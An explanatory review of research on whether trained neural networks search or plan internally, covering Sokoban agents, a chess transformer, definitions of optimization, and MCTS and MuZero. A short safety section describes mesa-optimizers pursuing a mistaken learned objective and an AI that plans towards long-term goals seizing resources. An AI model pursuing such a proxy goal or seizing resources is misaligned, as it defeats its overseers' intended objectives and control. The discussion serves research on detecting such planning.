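# Evidence for Internal Search and Planning in Trained Neural Networks

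## The question and the background it needs

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples or rewards rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some of them play chess or solve puzzles at a level that would require a person to think ahead. Researchers who study internal search and planning want to know whether such a network, between receiving an input and giving an output, works out possible future actions, compares them and picks one. The networks of most interest are those built without a search procedure, because any such procedure found in them would have come from training.

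An early and much-studied case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can push a box but never pull it, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on this game using only reward. After training, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept processing the unchanged board, and its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023), a talk on his attempt to replicate the work, Garriga-Alonso pointed out that the network had never been paused this way during training.

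The board did not change during the pause, so the improvement came from inside the network. Perhaps the network was forming a plan, and a few more rounds let it extend the plan or drop a bad one. A duller explanation is that the network might hold thousands of small rules of thumb, each covering a patch of the board. If some of these rules depend on the output of others, the collection could need several rounds to settle. Extra rounds would help in either case, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart. Understanding that work requires some vocabulary.

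### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, for instance a code for what stands on each square of a board, and the list passes through a series of layers. A layer takes in one list and puts out another. In the simplest kind, each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs, put through a simple function such as one that turns every negative value into zero. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list coming in, h is the list going out, f is the simple function, and W and b hold the adjustable numbers. (Without f, a stack of such layers would amount to a single weighted sum, and depth would gain nothing.)

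The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. The numbers in h are activations, which the network computes for each input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. So if a network forms a plan for the current board, the plan must be in the activations, and the learned ability to form plans would be in the weights.

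Training starts from random weights. The network produces outputs, a formula scores them, and a procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score. It makes all those changes at once, and the process repeats, often millions of times. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that programmers specify an objective and a learning algorithm but do not set the individual weights. The score usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training input get the same score, even if one looks ahead and the other works by rote. The design of the network and the course of training may favour one over the other, but the objective does not determine which one training produces.

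### Recurrent networks and transformers

Two network designs are common in this research. One is the recurrent network, which keeps some of its activations from one step to the next. These stored activations are called its hidden state. At each step, the network computes a new state from the old one and the current input: s_t = g(s_{t−1}, x_t). The function g uses the same weights at every step. Because the state carries over, the network can continue an unfinished computation at the next step.

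The Sokoban player is a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times for every move, which amounts to nine layers of sequential computation (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square, so researchers can examine what the network stores about a given square. The forced pause makes sense only for a network that keeps a state between runs, because one without a state would give the same output for the same board however often it ran.

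Transformers, the design behind today's language models, split their input into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of activations, and the network passes information between tokens by an operation called attention. Each attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. A head computes a weight a_ij for every pair of tokens, based on how well a "query" computed at token i matches a "key" computed at token j. Token i then receives the sum of a_ij·v_j over all j, where v_j is the information available from token j. A large a_ij means that much of what reaches token i comes from token j, so researchers can read these weights as a rough map of where information travels. Between attention steps, a block of layers processes each token separately.

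Each step in a transformer reads a token's current activations and adds its result to them rather than replacing them. The running total is called the residual stream. Information added by an early layer can therefore be used by a much later one.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than words. Information can flow between any two squares in either direction, while in a standard language model a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The chess network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The full engine adds an external search program, but Jenner and colleagues removed it and let the network choose each move in a single forward pass, so any looking ahead has to happen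 within those 15 layers. A language model can do more computation, since it can write a token, add it to its input and run again. Anyone can read a plan that it writes out in text, but it is harder to establish what happens in the activations.

### Learning from reward

The Sokoban network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards. Guez and colleagues gave 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target, and subtracted 1 for moving a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The agent is trained to increase the return, the sum of rewards from the current step t onward: G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …, where γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

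Such a network typically outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes both in Leela, where the policy head, the final part that turns activations into probabilities over the legal moves, sits alongside a value head that predicts how the game will end. Neither output is a plan. A policy that puts 90% on "push left" may result from a long calculation or a reflex, and a high value implies that things should go well but doesn't specify the moves that get there.

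Training uses both outputs. After the agent has acted, the training program compares the return with the value the network had predicted. It then changes the weights to make the action more likely in similar situations if the return was higher than predicted, or less likely if it was lower. The change scales with the gap, (g_t − v), where g_t is the measured return and v is the prediction. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to consider alternatives or imagine what comes next.

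Some reinforcement learning systems do have such instructions built in. These model-based systems contain a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. A planning program uses the model to try out actions before the agent acts. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is a standard example. A model-free agent, such as the DRC, has no such model, and its network maps observations directly to a policy and a value.

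The term "model-free" can mislead because it describes only what the designers built into the agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) specify in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that model-free agents lack an *explicit* world model. Training may still give the network some way to predict the consequences of actions, and whether it did so for the Sokoban agent is the question in dispute.

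### A learned algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Guez and colleagues thought that their network had learned "an algorithm for approximate planning", meaning a procedure that works out its answer step by step and applies in the same way to new boards. Their main reason was that there are too many possible boards for a network to store an answer for each, whereas a procedure that works through the consequences of moves does not need stored answers. Such a procedure would also explain why the network does better with more steps. They argued from behaviour and deliberately did not tie planning to any particular inner mechanism. Bush and colleagues see a gap in this argument, because "complex learned heuristics" might produce the same behaviour in the environments tested.

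A heuristic is a rule of thumb. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024), which argues for this picture in a strong form, defines it as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that the network learned from its training data. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "bag of heuristics" for a mechanism that is neither a general method nor memorization. For example, when a language model is given 226 − 68, one unit becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond to other patterns. No single unit performs the subtraction, but their combined effects on the scores can give 158 the highest score.

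In chess, a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, often wins material. A player can discover this by working out the replies, but Jenner and colleagues note that a network might learn to play forks from their geometric pattern, without considering any later move. The transformer design gives this idea some support because a residual stream is well suited to adding up many small, independent contributions.

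The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that people form compact mental models because their memory, speed and energy are limited. A large network can store an enormous number of specific rules, so it has less need to find a compact model. If that is right, strong play on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm.

The difference between the two pictures is clearest in unfamiliar situations. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) illustrates this with street directions. A program with a consistent map of a city can find a way around a closed road, while one with a patchwork of rules for individual corners may give good directions when the roads are open but have no rule that fits the closure.

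However, the bag-of-heuristics essay allows that a network may search or plan, and holds only that the search would itself consist of heuristics. It also concedes that almost any computation can be described as a large enough bag of heuristics, which makes some versions of the view impossible to refute. It warns that researchers will tend to find more simple rules than complicated structures inside a network because simple rules are easier to find. Experiments can test how the parts work together. If a network plans, some of its activations should represent particular future actions or their effects, and changing those activations should change what it does now.

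### Why the answer matters for safety

A system that selects its actions by an internal criterion might use the wrong criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that carries out its own optimization a mesa-optimizer. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would score equally well in training whether it aimed for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Garriga-Alonso worries about the same ability on a larger scale, because an AI system that plans towards long-term goals may find that seizing resources helps it achieve many of them.

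Jenner is more reserved about the chess work's contribution. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that general methods for detecting internal planning would be useful, but that chess is an unusually clean setting and language models may look quite different. There may also be no separate criterion to find. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in the bag-of-heuristics essay, expected the heuristics in trained systems to become more general as the systems grew more powerful, but still not to divide neatly into an objective, a world model and a search.

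## What counts as search or planning

Whether a collection of heuristics can count as search depends on the definition of search, and researchers have used several. Look-ahead means using information about particular future moves to choose the present one, and it may involve only a single line of moves. Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them by some criterion and selecting one. Planning means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences. These definitions are harder to apply to a trained network than to a program written to search, because nobody has labelled the candidates or the criterion in the network.

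### An optimizer defined by its inner workings

Much of the later debate responds to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. They define it as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each option a score. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that improve the training score. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective. (*Mesa*, from the Greek for "below", is meant as the opposite of *meta*.) The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

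The search has to be internal because definitions based on results misclassify some systems. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) considered a definition on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance, since people without working livers earn nothing. Filan later noticed, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that real optimizers can also fail this test. Suppose a robot works out a route for carrying a vase across a room, while a second robot stands by to do the same if the first breaks down. Removing the first robot would not change where the vase ends up, even though that robot chose the route.

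A definition based on a system's internal workings avoids these cases. The bottle cap contains no search, and the only search involved took place in its designer's mind. But nobody can confirm that a system meets such a definition just by watching its behaviour. Filan wanted a test that could be applied by reading an algorithm without running it, but knew of none when he later reviewed his post. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

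Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, treats search as a matter of degree: the more candidates a process evaluates before it returns the best one, the more search-like it is. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, is near the search-like end of the scale, and a thermostat is near the other. Vendrov also mentions Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations by rearranging them. It finds the exact solution without trying a wrong one, so finding the best answer is poor evidence of search.

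An explicit objective may be the hardest requirement for a trained network to meet. According to *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a search may rank options without scoring them, and the ranking need not be consistent overall. For example, a network might favour plan A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would be generating and comparing plans, but it would have no single objective function, and so no clear mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search brings enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but acknowledged in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

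### Selection, control and outward behaviour

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the definition covers only one kind of optimization, selection, and leaves out control. In selection, a process can construct any option in its search space, get feedback on how good it is, and try another. Only the final choice matters. In control, a system gets one run through the world, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course from sensor readings. It may use a simple model of the world to track the target, yet steer by fixed formulas without comparing flight paths.

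A thermostat is also a controller. It stores its target temperature explicitly, so it meets one part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition but fails the rest. An ordinary thermostat compares the room temperature with its target and switches the heating accordingly, without estimating what the other choice would lead to. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that it could be redescribed as searching over the options "up" and "down", though it does not evaluate both.

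Selection and control overlap. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game only once and every move counts, but it also contains selection because it chooses each move by examining many alternatives. Demski tried several ways to sharpen the boundary and found counterexamples to each. Perfect feedback does not define selection, for instance, because chess programs search with only rough estimates of how good a position is. Demski came to suspect that the terms describe two kinds of analysis as much as two kinds of object, with selection examined from the inside and control judged from the outside. A trained Sokoban player is a controller, since it cannot take back a push, and researchers want to know whether it also contains selection.

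In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined the outside view more exactly. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly adjusting x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes x to 3 mid-run, x still ends up at about 1.414. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, as do a room with a thermostat and a growing tree, which will sprout again after losing a branch. A bottle cap does not, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

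Researchers can test for this by disturbing the system and checking whether it recovers, but recovery doesn't show that the system is searching, since the ball recovers too. The definition also doesn't apply neatly to the inside of a network. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) observes that an image classifier maps many different pictures to a few labels, layer by layer, and few people would call that the kind of optimization they worry about. Flint's idea of retargetability is more useful here. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target and leaves its competence intact. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory may send it to another corner of the room, but no such change will make the ball roll somewhere else.

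### Candidates that are hard to recognise

Textbook search programs store their candidates explicitly, for instance as a list of moves. NicholasKees and janus argue that a learned search probably would not, because good searchers simplify the problem first. Narrowing 1,024 possibilities to one takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten bits. Describing the problem in a way that leaves only 32 possibilities provides five of those bits before the system evaluates anything. Chess masters do something similar when they remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit. Their advantage in memorizing positions disappears when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that their concepts leave out most possible arrangements of the pieces.

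The more a network compresses its description of a candidate, the harder the candidate is to find, because fewer regularities remain to distinguish the description from noise. A network might also search over something other than solutions. A chess network, for example, could search for threats that any good plan must deal with, and complete plans might never appear in its activations. If researchers look for lists of moves and find none, they have ruled out only a search that uses such lists.

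The argument is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any failure to find hidden search. *Searching for Searching for Search* attempts a definition broad enough for every case, covering actions, intermediate points and outcomes, singly or in groups, and judges the result "useless" as a guide to what to look for. It recommends looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options. Each is more tightly defined than search, and finding one would narrow down what the rest of the process could be.

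### Whether training favours inner search

Researchers also disagree about how likely gradient descent is to produce a search in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect it. One is variety. Suppose that a task comes in N different instances, each needing its own policy, and that training can supply P bits of optimization in total. Building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) of these, and training spreads the rest over all the instances. Each instance then receives

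(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each bit of inner search requires 20 bits of training, then f(x) = 20x and the total becomes P/N + x(1 − 20/N). Inner search therefore increases the total only when there are more than 20 instances. With 1,000 instances, each bit of inner search adds 0.98 bits to the total. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Among other simplifications, it assumes that what training learns about one instance doesn't help with another, which leaves out general heuristics, the main alternative to search.

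Their other reason is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can compress a complicated policy into a short program. Even if training uses only one long maze, a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in that one. Other factors make search less likely. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, a penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance, and gradient descent can reach a search only if the half-built versions already improve the score.

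Vendrov attacks the compression argument, and the case runs as follows:

1. The argument counts a program as simple if its text is short, however long it takes to run.
2. By that measure, search often wins. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is a very short sorting program and a hopelessly slow one.
3. Gradient descent works within a fixed budget. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 kilobytes of working memory, and training looks for the best approximate answer that fits.
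4. Within such a budget, evaluating candidates uses computation and memory that a better direct policy could have used.
5. Gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for that cost.

Vendrov concludes that trained networks are much less likely to search than many researchers believe. This conclusion does not cover control, so a network might still pursue targets as a thermostat does. Vendrov also makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no direct policy that uses the network's limited resources better than search does.

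Commenters challenged the claim about short descriptions. One argued that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm, a measure of size that need not track description length. Vendrov also argued that if large networks encoded short programs, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100, but put the practical limit in 2022 at about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that a network could have many ways to vary without any single weight being removable, and that norm and description length might turn out to be nearly equivalent measures of simplicity. Vendrov agreed that proof of this equivalence would matter.

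In the other main reply, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) agrees that generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones takes too much computation, but denies that search has to work this way. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process can generate its own shortcuts by dropping constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which corridors to try first. It can also split a problem into smaller ones and apply the same procedure to each. Vendrov and another commenter objected that the definition includes Gauss-Jordan elimination and even lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that handle only a few problems.

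Vendrov partly agreed, accepting that because there are general ways to generate shortcuts, there is strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. Vendrov also accepted that splitting up problems favours search, but only in recurrent networks, and still thought the compression argument was wrong. NicholasKees and janus explain that the architecture matters because each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a network that evaluates candidates at several depths must learn the evaluation separately each time.

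By the end of this exchange, the two sides largely agreed that inner search is most likely in varied tasks that offer few shortcuts and in networks that can repeat a computation. The Sokoban player meets these conditions unusually well, because it is recurrent and Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 900,000 levels. Finding search there would therefore provide little evidence about whether language models search. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model in which an agent can take steps that change only its internal state. Reward alone can teach the agent to take such steps when they eventually lead to a better action, though this depends on what the policy can already do when training starts.

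### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that they could test on an agent with no built-in world model. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They compare this with classical AI, which treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and neuroscience, which describes it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult a world model, but Bush and colleagues accept any way of predicting consequences. They consider only planning at the moment of decision, which excludes systems that use a model during training and then act without it.

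Their definition is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' because it does not require an explicit objective function or a comparison between plans. An agent could satisfy it by making one plan and repairing it. The definition is also stricter in that it excludes searches over anything other than future actions.

Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish. Bush and colleagues count an agent's avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of it. But a network could also improve a plan by following a local rule, such as "erase any step that leads into a wall". That rule responds to what would happen next, so it might count as a very small prediction. Whether many such rules together count as evaluation is part of the old dispute about heuristics. Experiments can make progress on this question only by showing how far ahead the predictions reach.

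### One maze, three ways to solve it

A small maze makes the differences concrete. In the diagram, # is a wall, S the start and G the goal.

```
#######
#S...G#
#.###.#
#.....#
#######
```

One system is a lookup table that stores "right" for each square of the top corridor up to the goal and has no useful entries for other squares. Another follows a rule to set off to the right, keep its left hand on the wall, and stop at the goal. The third searches. It writes 0 on the goal, 1 on the open squares next to it, 2 on their unmarked neighbours, and so on until the numbers reach the squares next to the player. Then it moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. In this maze all three systems go right four times, so nobody could tell them apart by watching, but they behave differently when the maze is changed.

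| Change to the maze | Lookup table | Wall-following | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 moves | 4 moves | 4 moves |
| A wall blocks the middle square of the top corridor | Stuck after 1 move | 10 moves, including a trip into the dead end | 8 moves |
| The goal moves to the bottom left corner | Walks to the old goal and stops | 10 moves | 2 moves |
| The inner wall disappears and the goal moves to the centre | Walks to the old goal and stops | Circles the room forever | 3 moves |

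When the corridor is blocked, the player first moves down from the start because of a wall two squares to the right that it has not yet touched. This first move shows that the player searches. Reaching the goal in the changed maze would not have been enough to show this, because the wall-follower reaches it too.

The search finds the shortest route while storing only one number per square, never a whole route. Someone looking for a list of candidate paths would wrongly conclude that no search was taking place, a mistake NicholasKees and janus warn about. The numbers also take time to spread. In the blocked maze, they need seven rounds to reach the square below the start, so a system that had to move after five would be guessing. A pause would help it, but not the other two systems. Writing the 0 on a different square would redirect the search there, whereas the wall-follower stores no goal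 to change.

The lookup table contains future actions. Its entry for the third square of the corridor is the player's third move, and anyone can read it in advance. But changing that entry has no effect on the first move, so a system can contain future actions without using them to decide what to do now.

With enough memory, a lookup table could pass every test above. The area inside the outer wall has 15 squares, which gives fewer than seven million combinations of walls, start and goal, and a table could hold the right move for each. Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model, which learns every output separately, is never a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs. A table would not work for real Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' version has 64 squares with seven possible contents each, or about 10⁵⁴ patterns, and although most of these are not legal boards, there are still far too many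 legal ones to store.

A policy trained to imitate search is a more realistic hard case. The game-playing program AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions before it moves, and its policy network learns to predict the result of that search. In the discussion of Vendrov's post, one commenter thought that this network "definitely" performs search, while Vendrov expected that it does not. A summary of Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimisation, which works out an answer on the spot by looking through possible solutions, from amortised optimisation, which evaluates a function learned beforehand. Running a policy network once is amortised in this sense, but the network's training history is compatible with the learned function either containing a few rounds of search, like the spreading numbers in the maze, or matching patterns that tend to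 go with good moves.

### A graded checklist

The maze example suggests several things to look for in a trained network, listed in rough order of how much they establish. A network is looking ahead if it represents future actions and uses those representations. It is searching if it also compares alternatives by some criterion, and planning if it chooses between sequences of actions by their predicted consequences. The last two items on the list concern performance, and they support the others but could have other causes.

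1. The network represents future actions. Researchers can read later moves, or their effects, from its activations more accurately than from the input alone. The lookup table shows how little this proves by itself.
2. It uses them. Changing the representation of a later action changes the present one in the expected way. For language models, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that is merely compatible with a plan from places in the network where it affects the output, and *What's the plan?* (2026) requires in addition that a planned word shape the words leading up to it.
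3. It compares alternatives. At least two incompatible options are present in the activations, and the choice depends on how they stand against each other. A single line of moves that the network follows or repairs does not meet this condition.
4. It predicts consequences. The network represents what an action would lead to, and its preference changes when that outcome changes, as when a wall further along the corridor reverses the first move in the maze.
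5. More computation helps. Given extra rounds on an unchanged input, the network chooses better. The evidence is stronger if the represented plan improves at the same time.
6. The procedure works on unfamiliar cases. How much this shows depends on the cases, since wall-following copes with a blocked corridor and fails in an open room. The best tests are those on which the likeliest heuristics would give a different answer from a search.

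## Planning that is built in or copied from a search program

Some systems are known to search because engineers wrote the search into them. Researchers can limit or switch off this search and measure what changes. By contrast, a network trained to copy a search program's answers receives the results of a search but not the procedure.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

AlphaZero chooses its moves in chess, Go and shogi by Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The program grows a tree of possible futures from the present position. Each round, called a simulation, has four phases, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as follows:

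1. Select. From the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches one it has not tried.
2. Expand. It adds the position that this move leads to.
3. Evaluate. A neural network estimates the new position's value, v, and gives each move available there a prior probability, P.
4. Back up. For every move on the path, the program includes v in the move's average value, Q, and adds one to its visit count, N.

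Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the score of move a in position s as

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b in that position and c is about 1.25 in a small tree. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

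Suppose a one-player puzzle offers two moves, left and right, and each value is an estimated chance of solving the puzzle. The network gives left a prior of 0.6 and right a prior of 0.4. An untried move has Q = 0, and the tie in the first round goes to the move with the higher prior.

| Round | Score of left | Score of right | Value of the new position | Left: visits, average | Right: visits, average |
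|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (after left) | 1, 0.50 | 0, – |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.1 (after left) | 2, 0.30 | 0, – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.6 (after right) | 2, 0.30 | 1, 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.8 (after right) | 2, 0.30 | 2, 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.7 (after right) | 2, 0.30 | 3, 0.70 |

In round 2 the program looks one move further along the left branch and finds a poor position, which pulls the average down to 0.3. That is enough to make right worth trying, and right keeps the lead from then on. The program then plays the move with the most visits, or picks at random in proportion to them. The network initially preferred left by 60 to 40, and after five rounds the visits favour right by 60 to 40. (In a two-player game the program also has to reverse the values at alternate levels, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.)

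### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero has the exact rules of its game, so it knows where each move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero uses a learned model inside the tree instead. The model has three parts:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns recent boards or screen images into a hidden state.
- r, s′ = g(s, a) predicts the reward and the next hidden state if the agent takes action a.
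- p, v = f(s) gives the policy and value for a hidden state.

The search works as before, with g supplying each new position and f evaluating it. The engineers wrote the search procedure, and training determines h, g and f. Training takes a stretch of real play and applies g for five steps, using the actions the agent took. It compares the predicted rewards with the rewards received, the predicted values with the later results, and the predicted policies with the visit counts from the search. This comparison does not require the hidden state to describe the board, so the state can leave out whatever does not help with the three predictions.

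In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go it kept improving with searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested this might be because the model was less accurate there.

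### Designs that leave more of the planning to training

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) divides the fixed and learned parts differently. The agent imagined one future per available action, using a model trained in advance. It learned how to interpret these futures, and could learn to ignore them. With five-step futures it solved 85% of Sokoban levels, against less than 60% for a standard model-free agent. It did about as well with a deliberately poor model, because it had learned how far to trust the predictions. With the same poor model, the performance of a version that simply added up the predicted rewards and values collapsed.

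In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) kept the tree, the order of the phases and the exact simulator from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Their network learned what to record at each position, which branch to follow and how to update earlier positions. It outperformed ordinary MCTS in small searches on Sokoban.

*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) builds in a procedure much like the spreading numbers in the maze example. In each of K rounds, the network uses the neighbouring squares' values to calculate a value for each action at every square, then keeps the highest. The number of rounds and the rule of keeping the highest value are fixed, while the network learns a map of rewards and the effect of each action. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that these networks still do not fully learn to rule out impossible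 moves and often get stuck.

In *Thinker* (2023), the agent also chooses what to explore, learning which actions to try in a learned model before it takes a real one. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps MuZero's tree search but divides the hidden state into separate slots for objects.

### How much the search contributes

MuZero uses search to produce the policy that the network learns to imitate, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves when the finished agent plays. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates these three uses on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board and Atari games. It scores each variant from 0% for a randomly initialized policy to 100% for the full system, and reports medians across the tasks.

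A variant that looked only one step ahead in training, and did not search when choosing moves, reached 46.7%. Using deeper search only to produce training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both gave 90.3%, even though the finished agent played from its policy network alone. Searching during play added the remaining 10 points or so, but it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

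A policy network can keep most of the strength that search gave it during training, even when it runs without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw a similar effect in Atari games and suggested that the raw policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". However, a network can learn to make the better moves that search finds without learning to search.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go, so how hard a task looks is a poor guide to how much look-ahead it needs. Performance collapsed when they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands moves evenly regardless of their prior probability. This happened even with an exact simulator, so errors in the learned model could not be the cause. They suspected the cause was the value estimates, which are less reliable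 after moves that the policy rarely makes.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

The learned model has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions with the true results of action sequences in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers removed the value network from the search and gave every action the same prior. The search then failed completely in two of the three environments. Restoring the learned prior kept the search closer to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate, but in Breakout it still did no better than the policy network alone.

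Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurred after 20. One Gomoku search tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and moves made after the game had ended. MuZero still played well, partly because the search averages many value estimates, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates tended to cancel. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search ran to thousands of simulations.

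MuZero searches by design, yet some of the futures it predicts during search are impossible, and others are blurry when decoded. Researchers who examine a trained network's internals therefore can't rule out planning just because its predicted futures are inaccurate.

### Training a network on a search program's output

According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), AlphaZero trains its policy to match the visit counts at the root and its value to match the result of the finished game. If π(a) is the share of visits that move a received and p(a) is the network's probability for it, training reduces −Σ_a π(a) log p(a), which is smallest when p equals π. In the puzzle above, the 60 to 40 preference for left would shift towards 40 to 60. The next search then starts from a better prior, and the cycle repeats.

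Leela Chess Zero's transformers also learn from visit counts. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons why this training poorly suits a network that plays without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search on later moves either. The training games also come from a stronger player, so the network meets different positions when it plays on its own. They trained one of these networks further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

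A network can also copy a program of a quite different design. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading conventional chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, receives a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, a program runs the transformer once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

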